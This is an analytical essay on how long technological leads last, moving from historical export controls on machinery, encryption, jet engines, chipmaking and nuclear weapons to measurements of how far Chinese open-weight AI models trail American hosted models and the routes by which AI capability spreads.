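| Nuclear weapons | Designs, and later nuclear material | United States from 1945, with most other states from 1968 | The first rival took four years, and there are nine nuclear states after eighty |
| Industrial goods with military uses | Exports to the Soviet bloc | United States and its allies (CoCom), 1949 to 1994 | Soviet industry stayed behind, but some goods got through |

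Six hand-picked cases can't give a reliable success rate, but they differ in ways that help to explain the results.

### Machinery and encryption

*Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists eleven British statutes from 1695 to 1799 that restricted the emigration of skilled workers or the export of their machines. They began with textiles and came to cover metalworking, paper, glass, pottery and leather. The official reason, according to the mathematician Charles Babbage in *On the Exportation of Machinery*, was fear that foreigners would use British machines to compete with British manufacturers. Babbage objected that the ban sacrificed the interests of machine makers to those of machine users.

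The best-known leak of British textile technology came through Samuel Slater, who had learned the cotton trade in a Derbyshire mill that used Richard Arkwright's spinning machines. In 1789 he sailed for America posing as a farm labourer, and he later rebuilt the machines in Rhode Island, largely from memory. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* notes that foreigners who bought British machines or obtained the designs often made little progress until they also hired experienced British workers. Such skill was scarce, but one person could know enough to transfer the technology.

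Jeremy studied the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated the bans, and concluded that enforcement became steadily harder and the bans more contradictory. Samuel Mearbeck, an emigrant he cites, wrote to his mother from Boston in 1817 that American customs officers had asked how he got his cutlery tools out of England without swearing a false oath. He answered with a satirical verse that blames the person who imposes an oath rather than the one who takes it. Parliament lifted the ban on workers emigrating in 1824 and the ban on exporting machines in 1843. Britain remained the leading industrial economy for decades after copies of its machines were running abroad, so the spread of its technology did not end its lead by itself.

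American controls on encryption failed faster. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and generally let companies export only versions with short keys, often 40 bits long. American users could have 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so there are about a trillion possible 40-bit keys and about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> times as many 128-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key from a web browser in eight days.

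Meanwhile, Americans were giving strong encryption away. The mathematics was already in published journals, and any ordinary computer could run it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon reached computers abroad. Supporters later printed its source code in books, because the export rules did not cover printed matter, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages. Daniel Bernstein, the cryptographer who later questioned NIST's curves, sued for the right to publish his own code, and federal courts sided with him on free speech grounds. The government dropped most of the export controls in January 2000.

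### Jet engines and chipmaking machines

Jet engine technology also spread to rivals at first. In 1946 Britain sold the Soviet Union some Rolls-Royce Nene engines. Soviet engineers copied them, and a few years later the copies powered the MiG-15 fighters that fought over Korea.

Modern engines have proved much harder. The hottest blades in the turbofans that power fighters and airliners work in gas hotter than their metal's melting point. They survive because makers cast each blade as a single crystal with tiny cooling channels inside. According to Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, a tenth-of-a-millimetre variation in one part can affect the whole system, and only a handful of producers have the expertise. They add in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine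 fighter. Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019) that China had worked on such engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade. Even so, he said, its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests, and its engineers couldn't work out why.

China has since put its own engines into its most advanced fighters, so the lead was not permanent. But its new airliner, the C919, still uses engines from a joint venture of General Electric and the French company Safran, and in 2025 the US government suspended their supply for several weeks.

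ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, gave up trying to make them. To produce the light, a laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with extremely smooth mirrors made by Zeiss in Germany. The Dutch government has not let ASML ship an EUV machine to China.

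ASML's lead in extreme ultraviolet lithography has a shorter record than the lead in jet engines. ASML delivered its first prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began mass production with the technology only around 2019. Late in 2025, a Chinese team that included former ASML engineers reportedly had a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. If China takes as long as ASML did to get from prototype to mass production, it will get there in the late 2030s, though it may well be quicker because it already knows the technology can work.

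### Nuclear weapons and CoCom

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. Spies, notably the physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union a detailed account of the American design, and the Soviets tested a close copy in 1949. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear states by the 1970s, but there are only nine now.

A nuclear bomb design can be shared on paper, but a bomb also needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are hard to build and hide. Libya bought centrifuges and a bomb design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but it was still far from having a weapon when it gave up its program in 2003. Controls only partly explain why so few countries have nuclear weapons. Japan and Germany could have built a bomb but chose not to, partly because the United States protected them.

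CoCom was a committee in which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan agreed on goods that their companies should not sell to the Soviet bloc. Submarine propellers show how it worked and how it failed. According to Gilli and Gilli, the Soviet Union learned from a spy ring in the US Navy how to make quieter propellers, but its milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. The control held until the early 1980s, when companies in two member countries broke the rules. Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union machines that were accurate enough, and a Norwegian company supplied the control equipment for them. Soviet industry also lagged for other reasons, such as central planning, so it is hard to say how much of the delay CoCom caused.

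In the cases where the technology leaked, a rival needed only information that a person could carry abroad in memory or on a disk. Where the lead held, the rival also needed equipment that few suppliers could make, or skills spread across thousands of people.

### Why modern weapons are harder to copy

Andrea and Mauro Gilli have developed a theory of this difference. They argue that followers gain an advantage from copying what works and avoiding the leader's mistakes only if their own industry is good enough to use what they learn and the leader's knowledge is of a kind that others can acquire. Both conditions held around 1900, but they think neither holds for today's most advanced weapons. Other scholars of international relations have often assumed that followers have the advantage.

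The first case is HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship that made all earlier battleships obsolete in 1906. Germany matched it within three to five years, even though it had little more than a decade of experience building warships of this kind and its navy had held back research on turbines and long-range guns. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets shot about equally well, with 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hitting their targets.

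Their second case is China's attempt to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. China started in the late 1990s with many more advantages than Germany had, including a fast-growing economy, foreign investment and large-scale cyber-espionage. They judged that China's stealth fighter was still inferior twenty years later.

Gilli and Gilli attribute the contrast to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. If any two parts can interfere with each other, 300 parts make about 45,000 possible pairs and 300,000 parts make about 45 billion. Most of those pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Much of what they learn is tacit, meaning they know it from experience and couldn't fully write it down. That makes it hard to steal, as the former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors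 wrote in a passage that Gilli and Gilli quote.

Even the leader can lose such knowledge. When the United States wanted to refurbish some of its nuclear warheads, it could no longer make one of the materials, codenamed Fogbank. It had kept few records, and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million. It is also no longer possible for one person to carry a whole design abroad, as Slater did, when more than 6,000 engineers have worked on the F-35, the F-22's successor in production.

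Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology, doubts that the Dreadnought and the F-22 are comparable. He sees the Dreadnought as a new arrangement of existing parts, which is easier to copy than the research behind stealth. In The Diplomat, Gilli and Gilli answer that the Dreadnought's turbines, steel and fire control were themselves new, and that the F-22 also built on earlier stealth aircraft and engines. The reply is fair, but two cases are weak evidence for a claim about 150 years. Another critique in The Diplomat (2019) is harder to answer. It argues that governments impose export controls because technical barriers alone are not high enough, so the controls and patents may have caused some of the delay that Gilli and Gilli attribute to complexity.

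Matching the best American aircraft is also a demanding test of whether China has caught up. China now builds stealth fighters in large numbers, and somewhat worse fighters may be good enough if there are more of them. The theory is more useful for explaining why copying takes decades than for showing that a leader is safe.

### How quickly countries take up a technology

All these cases concern rivals who wanted to make a technology themselves. Economists have better data on how technologies spread to users. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimated how long after a technology's invention each country began to use it, from data on 15 technologies in 166 countries since 1820. The average was 47 years, or 45 in the version published in 2010.

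They inferred the starting dates from the shape of later growth. In their model, one part of a technology's growth in a country is inversely proportional to the time since it arrived. This part is four times as large after five years as after twenty, so if growth is still slowing sharply, that suggests a late start. For steam and motor ships, which they date to 1788, the model gives starting years for merchant fleets of 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. They left out about a third of their estimates because they were implausible or too imprecise.

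Newer technologies spread faster. On average, a technology invented ten years later took 4.3 years less to reach a country. The trend was almost as strong before 1950 as after, so computers can't fully explain it. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a study by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the method to 31 technologies. The last column of the table gives the study's estimate of how intensively developing economies use each technology once they have it, compared with advanced economies.

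| Technology and year of invention | Average lag in years (Comin and Hobijn 2008) | Average lag in years (Fink and colleagues) | Intensity of use in developing economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail freight, 1825 | 83 | 75 | 74% |
| Telephone, 1876 | 54 | 51 | 28% |
| Electricity, 1882 | 57 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars, 1885 | 46 | 39 | 24% |
| Personal computers, 1973 | 14 | 14 | 50% |
| Internet, 1983 | 8 | 6 | 44% |
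| 4G mobile networks, 2009 | not covered | 2 | 135% |

Solar power and electric cars are exceptions to the trend. Solar power, dated to 1954, took 56 years on average, and electric cars, dated to a 1973 prototype, took 37. A technology can exist for decades before it is cheap enough for most countries to want it.

The internet reached the average country within six to eight years, but developing economies still use it less than half as intensively as advanced ones. The gap for computers and the internet is about as wide as the gap for electricity. Fink and colleagues suggest that poorer countries may be closing such gaps in digital technology, based on a high figure for 4G that measures how many people live within reach of a signal rather than how much they use it. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that the gap between countries in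 their use of a typical technology closes by about 4 percent a year, so it takes about 17 years to halve.

Lock-in depends more on intensive use than on first use, because casual users can leave easily. If AI spreads as the internet did, it will reach nearly every country within a few years, but users will take much longer to make commitments that are hard to undo. A leader would then have to stay ahead for longer than one would expect from adoption figures.

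### Ding's argument for wide use at home

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that intensive use also decides which countries become powerful. In an interview with The Wire China, he distinguishes invention (the first breakthrough) from innovation (its first practical application) and diffusion (its spread to users). Innovation may matter most for a new drug, but he thinks diffusion always matters most for a general-purpose technology, because the full gains come only when many other industries have changed to use it. Factories, for example, gained most from electricity after their owners replaced the central steam engine and its shafts and belts with a separate motor for each machine.

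He is arguing against what political scientists call leading-sector theory. It holds that a country rises by dominating a fast-growing new industry, earning monopoly profits on exports until others catch up, and investing those profits in further growth. A government that hopes to lock in a lead in AI usually reasons this way.

Ding tests the two theories on three industrial revolutions. According to leading-sector theory, cotton textiles drove Britain's rise in the first, from 1760 to 1840. Ding credits the slower spread of iron machinery through the whole economy, which depended more on many competent mechanics than on a few inventors like James Watt. Between 1870 and 1914, Germany led in advanced chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. American manufacturers had learned to make interchangeable parts and used the method for products from sewing machines to bicycles,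 and universities across the country trained mechanical engineers.

Japan is Ding's third case. By the 1980s it dominated consumer electronics and important semiconductor components, and many Americans expected it to overtake them. Ding told Schneider in *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that Japan reached about 90 percent of American productivity and then stalled in the 1990s. Its businesses had been slower to adopt computers, and its universities had trained too few software engineers. He adds that the Soviet Union excelled at research and at projects like Sputnik but could not spread computers through a planned economy.

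The cases are a good reason not to judge a country by its inventions, but they don't prove that diffusion causes national success. Ding accepts that fiscal and monetary policy also held Japan back, and that rich countries adopt technology faster because they can afford to. Comin and colleagues found that the same countries tend to be ahead in adopting one technology after another. Broad skills, which Ding emphasizes, could explain this pattern, but wealth or good government could explain it just as well.

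Ding (2023) applied the argument to China in testimony to the US Senate, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*. He sorted the indicators in a global innovation ranking for 2020 into those that measure innovation and those that measure diffusion. China's average rank was 13.8 on the innovation indicators, close to the American 11.9, but 47.2 on the diffusion indicators, against 26.9 for the United States. China had 29 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 159 in the United States.

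These figures are several years old, and the Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that China may already be years ahead in deploying AI in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. That would weaken Ding's forecast for China but not his theory, since both sides agree that deployment matters.

Ding's recommendations follow from the theory. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he argues that the United States is training for a sprint to artificial general intelligence, which many people in national security expect to be over within a few years. He expects a marathon in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies, and wants a national strategy for it. In the Senate testimony, he proposed that community colleges train more people to apply AI and that applied technology centres and field services help small businesses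 adopt it. He told Schneider that a wide range of universities and smaller companies should also have access to computing power, and mentioned vouchers as a way to help small firms learn from leading ones.

Standards play a different role in this theory than in a plan for lock-in. Ding told The Wire China that general-purpose technologies spread more easily when a national market shares technical standards, and more slowly when a few strong firms dominate it. A government that helped one company dominate its home market, in the hope of an advantage abroad, might therefore slow the adoption that Ding thinks matters most.

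### AI models and AI chips

Ding and the Gillis disagree less than they seem to. Ding told the Senate that his argument is about economic growth and applies less to military power or control of supply chains, where being first may matter more. The Gillis are concerned with whether a rival can make the technology at all.

A finished AI model is closer to encryption software than to a jet engine in how easily it can be copied. Its weights will run on any large enough set of suitable chips, and a copy performs exactly like the original. Weapons software is harder to transfer because, for example, a fighter's software has to work with that fighter's own radar, engine and controls. Gilli and Gilli blame software for most of the delays in modern weapons.

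Training a new frontier model takes tacit skill. Engineers learn from failed attempts which data and settings work, and companies don't publish everything they learn. However, researchers change employers, and a few of them probably take with them a larger share of the important knowledge than a few of the F-35's engineers could. A follower can also test its model against the leader's in an afternoon, while an engine maker may wait months for a test in which the engine explodes. If rivals can get models of similar quality, then Ding's theory applies, and the countries that use them most will gain most.

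The Gillis' theory fits chips much better. A company with the complete design of an advanced AI chip still needs EUV machines or a substitute, and a factory whose staff have spent years learning to make good chips in it. Finished chips are easier to get than the ability to make them, because smugglers can move them across borders. This is a weakness of the current US export controls.

A hosted frontier model depends on both training know-how and chips. Rivals may learn how to train one and still lack the chips, so a lasting lead in models would probably have to come from the lead in chips.

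## Measuring how long an AI lead lasts

A lead in AI models helps lock in customers only if it lasts until they have settled on a supplier. By most measurements from 2026, the best open models, nearly all of them Chinese, are four to eight months behind the best American hosted models. The estimates vary partly because researchers count the months in different ways. Depending on the buyer, a six-month lag can matter a great deal or not at all.

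### How researchers count the months

Researchers measure a lag by counting the months between the leader's first test score at least as high as the follower's and the follower's own score. In April 2026, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open model that scores 151.6 on the capability index of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. OpenAI's GPT-5 had fallen just short of that in August 2025, with 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it in November, with 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind when it came out.

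This kind of lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. If no open model had beaten Kimi K2.6 by the end of May, the lag would have been more than six months. Epoch AI evens this out by averaging the lag across every day of a period.

The index exists because no single test can follow AI for long. Models soon get nearly everything right, and few models have taken exactly the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests using item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability *C*, and each test a difficulty *D* and a steepness *s*, and assumes that

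expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−s(C − D)</sup>)

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the recorded scores. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent. Suppose one model scores 90 percent on an easy test and 50 percent on a hard one, so its odds of a right answer are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1. Another model has taken only the hard test and scored 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. If the two tests are equally steep, its odds should also be nine times as high on the easy test, or 9 to 4, which is a score of about 69 percent. The index can therefore compare models that have only some of their tests in common.

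The points are arbitrary units. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, and the other scores move as new results come in. In October 2025, Epoch AI put open models about 7 points behind and compared this to the gap between GPT-5 and o3, an earlier OpenAI model. By May 2026, GPT-5 and o3 were less than 3 points apart on the revised index. Epoch AI reported that open models were 8 points behind that month, but because the scores had been revised, this doesn't show that the gap had grown by exactly one point.

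The rule for deciding when a follower has caught up matters even more. Because every score is an estimate, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the test results. It counts an open model as level with an earlier leader if the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of these runs. This rule favors the follower, and it gave an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. Requiring the open model's best estimate to be higher than the leader's would have given an average of six months.

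### What the measurements show

Two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), run their own tests. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model, in April, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers another, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. AISI concentrates on cyber skills, such as finding flaws in software and breaking into networks. It published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) in December. Epoch AI also has a cyber index, which Barry used in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* to place Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Among its findings, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a test of whether models can reason about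 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

| As of | Follower | Skills tested | Lag behind the leaders | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Open models | General | 3 months on average since 2023 | Epoch AI |
| December 2025 | Chinese models | General | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | about 8 months | CAISI |
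| May 2026 | Open models | General | 4 months on average since January | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | about 6 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Open models | Furniture assembly | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber | about 4 months | AISI |

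The first two rows differ even though they use the same index for nearly the same years and most leading Chinese models are open. Part of the difference is real, because Meta's Llama models, which are American, were among the best open models in 2024 and put open models as a group ahead of Chinese ones. The rest probably comes from the counting. In the comparison of countries, Epoch AI counted a Chinese model as matching an American one only if its score was within one point. The 14-month maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI released that April.

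In spring 2026, CAISI's estimate was twice Epoch AI's. They measured slightly different things, since CAISI judged one model and Epoch AI followed whichever open model was best on each day. CAISI also uses some private tests, on which open models tend to do worse.

The lag shows no clear trend. In cyber skills, AISI had found open models six to ten months behind through most of 2025. Its July figure was lower, and in December it judged that the gap had "broadly held" since then. On general skills, Epoch AI's average rose slightly, from three months to four. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same figure from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

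### Kimi K3 and the claim that the gap was down to weeks

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, some American commentators concluded that China had caught up. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that a gap people had put at six to eight months was now "something approaching a matter of weeks". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, which quotes him, reports that the model beat the leading American models in some rankings, including one for coding the visible parts of websites.

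A week after the release, the two governments published their own results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns partial credit for intermediate stages, such as making V8 crash. The highest stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target.

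The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. To take over the network, the model has to complete a chain of 32 steps that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench, arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
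| The Last Ones, complete attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at these tasks. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on average in the simulated network.

The gap was larger when the test required finishing the attack. Kimi K3 got about 60 percent as far through the network as the American models on average, but it finished the attack only once in ten attempts, while the two best American models finished it six and seven times. Someone who wants a list of weaknesses to investigate might find Kimi K3 and the American models almost interchangeable, but someone who wants a complete attack would not.

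The samples are small. Even if Kimi K3 could achieve arbitrary code execution 7 percent of the time, it would fail all 41 tasks about one time in twenty. The network also had no defenders, and the developers had switched off some safeguards on the American models, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance from them. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a gap of only a few weeks. In CAISI's earlier tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 41 percent on ExploitBench. That model came out in April, so Kimi K3 was at least twelve weeks behind on this measure.

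It was not very far behind in time, though. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI found that it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model could complete the hardest network. AISI had warned in July that open models might not repeat the jump in cyber skills that the best American models had made in April, but an open model did so within months. A wide gap in scores can therefore close quickly if it came from a recent jump by the leaders.

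### What a lag in months leaves out

Leading American companies do not release all their best models, for safety or competitive reasons. Epoch AI can measure only models with enough public test results, so it warns that its figure may understate the true gap. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and its follower releases models as soon as they are ready, the real lag in know-how is three months longer than the measured one. This extra lag matters for research and military use, but less for winning customers, who can't buy an unreleased model.

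The measured lag may also be shorter than the real one because developers tune their models to well-known tests. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest how large this effect could be. SWE-Bench Verified is a public test in which models fix bugs in real software projects. PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, tests whether models can rewrite a program in another programming language.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
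|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 75% | 87% | 81% | 90% |
| PortBench (private) | 42% | 61% | 78% | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions (public) | 91% | 91% | 96% | 93% |

GLM-5.2 got 93 percent of GPT-5.5's score on the public coding test but only 53 percent on the private one. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding. Opus 4.7 was only two months old when GLM-5.2 came out, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse on PortBench than Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

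Besides tuning, another explanation may be that PortBench is harder, since hard tests separate models that look alike on easier ones. Every model scored above 90 percent on the science questions and at least 95 percent on CAISI's three mathematics tests, which leaves little room for a gap to appear. A follower can therefore look level with the leader on these tests even if its developer hasn't tuned the model for them.

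A lag in months also doesn't measure how much more useful the leader's model is, which depends on how much the leaders improved during those months. On the furniture test, the best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months. If it had risen evenly, a follower seven months behind would score 44 percent, 36 points below the leader. In a year of slow progress, a follower with the same lag might be only a few points behind.

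The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring what a customer would pay for. AI agents attempt real freelance projects, and the score is the share of results at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. All three are American hosted models, and Fable 5.2 completes about twice as much acceptable work as either of the others. The best score rose by about 3 points a month over this period. At that pace, a follower six months behind would score about 18 points lower.

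But a model that trails the leading ones can still be good enough for some purposes. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. An attacker who wanted to do this would gain little by waiting for a better model.

### Will cheap models converge on expensive ones?

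The lag might be about to shrink for a deeper reason. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, restate an argument that some of the same researchers made in 2025. It starts from the way training improves a model. Developers measure how badly a model predicts text by a number called its loss. Some loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict every word that a person will write. The rest, the reducible loss, falls as developers use more compute:

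reducible loss = A × C<sup>−α</sup>

Here *C* is the compute used in training, and *A* and *α* are constants. If *α* is 0.05, a commonly cited early estimate, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 11 percent. Fogelson and colleagues use a later estimate, in which halving the error takes about 90 times the compute. That implies an *α* of about 0.15, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 30 percent. Returns diminish at either value, because each tenfold increase removes the same percentage of a smaller remaining loss.

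A frontier developer that spends more every year and a developer on a fixed budget both benefit from cheaper chips and better training methods, so even the fixed budget buys more effective compute each year. The frontier developer's loss falls faster, but there is less and less left to remove. Eventually both losses are close to zero, and so is the difference between them. Fogelson and colleagues call the cheaper models "meek" and ask whether they will eventually catch up with the frontier.

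They say the answer depends on what people want from a model. Suppose a job has many small steps and the model has to get every one right. Both developers start with a model that makes a mistake on 4 percent of steps, and a hundredfold increase in effective compute halves this rate. In each period of the invented example below, the cheap developer's effective compute grows a hundredfold and the frontier developer's grows ten-thousandfold. The last two columns give the longest job that each model has an even chance of completing.

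| Period | Mistakes per step, cheap model | Mistakes per step, frontier model | Difference in percentage points | Longest job, cheap model | Longest job, frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4% | 4% | 0 | 17 steps | 17 steps |
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 1.00 | 34 steps | 69 steps |
| 2 | 1% | 0.25% | 0.75 | 69 steps | 277 steps |
| 3 | 0.5% | 0.06% | 0.44 | 138 steps | 1,109 steps |
| 4 | 0.25% | 0.02% | 0.23 | 277 steps | 4,436 steps |

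The difference in mistakes per step between the same two models grows at first and then shrinks towards nothing, but the frontier model's longest job goes from twice as long as the cheap model's to sixteen times as long. A programmer who checks the work after every few steps will soon see no reason to pay for the frontier model, while one who wants to hand over a month's work will find it further ahead every year.

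Fogelson and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a measure has an upper limit, as a percentage score does, the scores of cheap and expensive models always converge. If it has no limit and grows reasonably smoothly, they converge only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. This double logarithm grows very slowly, rising only from 1.4 to 1.7 in base 10 when compute goes from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>50</sup> operations.

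In chess, a lead in software matters for some purposes and not for others. The strongest programs may go on improving for a long time, but any cheap phone can already beat the world champion. A better program is therefore no more useful for beating people, but it still helps in a tournament between programs, where the best one can take the whole prize even if its lead is tiny. Government contracts can work in the same way, according to the paper.

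Capability indexes have no upper limit. The paper cites evidence that an index built with item response theory rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. On such a scale, diminishing returns would not close the gap between a developer whose spending keeps growing and one whose spending is fixed.

Even for measures that have a limit, the gap widens at first and may take a long time to close, which weakens the convergence argument. If *α* is 0.05 rather than 0.15, halving the error takes about a million times the compute instead of 90 times, and convergence takes about three times as long. Leaders may also keep their best methods secret, which would slow the low-budget developer further.

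The lags measured so far can't establish how long an AI lead lasts, because the leading followers are not on fixed budgets. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used nearly three times as much compute to train V4 Pro in 2026 as it had for V3 at the end of 2024. The followers have stayed a few months behind through growing investment as well as whatever they learn from the leaders.

### How many buyers a short lead can capture

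Suppose organisations choose an AI supplier every 24 months and their contract end dates are spread evenly, so that one in 24 chooses each month. The leader's AI becomes able to do a new job, such as checking insurance claims without supervision, seven months before its followers' AI does. During those seven months, only the leader can supply this service, and 7/24 of the organisations, or 29 percent, choose a supplier. With a lag of four months, the share is 17 percent. The rest choose when at least two suppliers can do the job.

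If buyers take longer to settle, the share is smaller. GSM took ten years to reach three-quarters of its market, and seven months is only 6 percent of ten years. Some buyers would also wait a few months if they knew a cheaper model was coming. Organisations that chose the leader can leave after two years, unless switching has become expensive by then.

The calculation holds only for buyers who are satisfied with the older level. By the time a follower's model can check insurance claims, the leader has a better one, but an insurer that only needs its claims checked can ignore this and compare prices. AISI estimated that an attempt at its 32-step network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Newer open models don't always save buyers as much. In one comparison, Kimi K3 cost an average of $0.95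 per task, slightly less than the $1.06 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and well below the $2.75 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

A buyer who always needs the best model will choose the leader whether the lag is seven months or one. Examples may include a bank defending itself against attackers who use the newest models and a drug company racing a rival to a patent. While the leader stays ahead, its lead determines all of these buyers' choices, rather than 29 percent of them. But these buyers will also be the quickest to leave if another company overtakes it.

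## How AI capability spreads to rivals

The leading Chinese AI companies are only months behind the American ones, so rivals can evidently reach a capability without the leader's permission. They can do so in five ways, none of which supplies everything a rival needs.

| Route | What the follower gets | What the follower still has to supply | Can the leader stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | A complete model, as good as its publisher could make it | Chips to run it | Not once the weights are out |
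| Published methods and moving staff | Know-how | Chips, data and a team | Partly, by keeping new methods secret |
| Distillation | Some of a hosted model's skills | A fairly good model to improve, and chips | Partly, by finding and blocking the accounts |
| Theft of weights | The leader's own model | Chips to run it | Partly, through better security |
| Falling costs | A lower price for the same capability | The rest of the money, and patience | No |

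### Open weights

Most developers that publish a model's weights don't release the training data or the training software, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Anyone who downloads such a model can adapt it to a new language or trade, but can't repeat the original training.

The framework is partly the work of Z.ai, which publishes some of the best open models, and it describes publication as irreversible. A developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one, because people can run their copies without the developer. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, so it fits on an ordinary hard drive and takes about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second. Moonshot could take the file off its site or publish a corrected version, but it couldn't switch off existing copies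 or make anyone install the correction. Developers also can't see what people do with copies of their open models.

Running a model as large as Kimi K3, which has about 2.8 trillion weights, is harder than downloading it. In nearly every layer, the weights form 896 groups called experts, and the model uses only 16 of them for each word or part of a word. It therefore needs less than 4 percent of its weights at any moment, but the next word may need different ones, so the chips must hold all of them in memory. AMD (2026), an American chipmaker, fitted one copy onto eight of its large AI chips, where the weights filled about two-thirds of the memory. It checked that the model could solve school mathematics problems but made no claim about speed.

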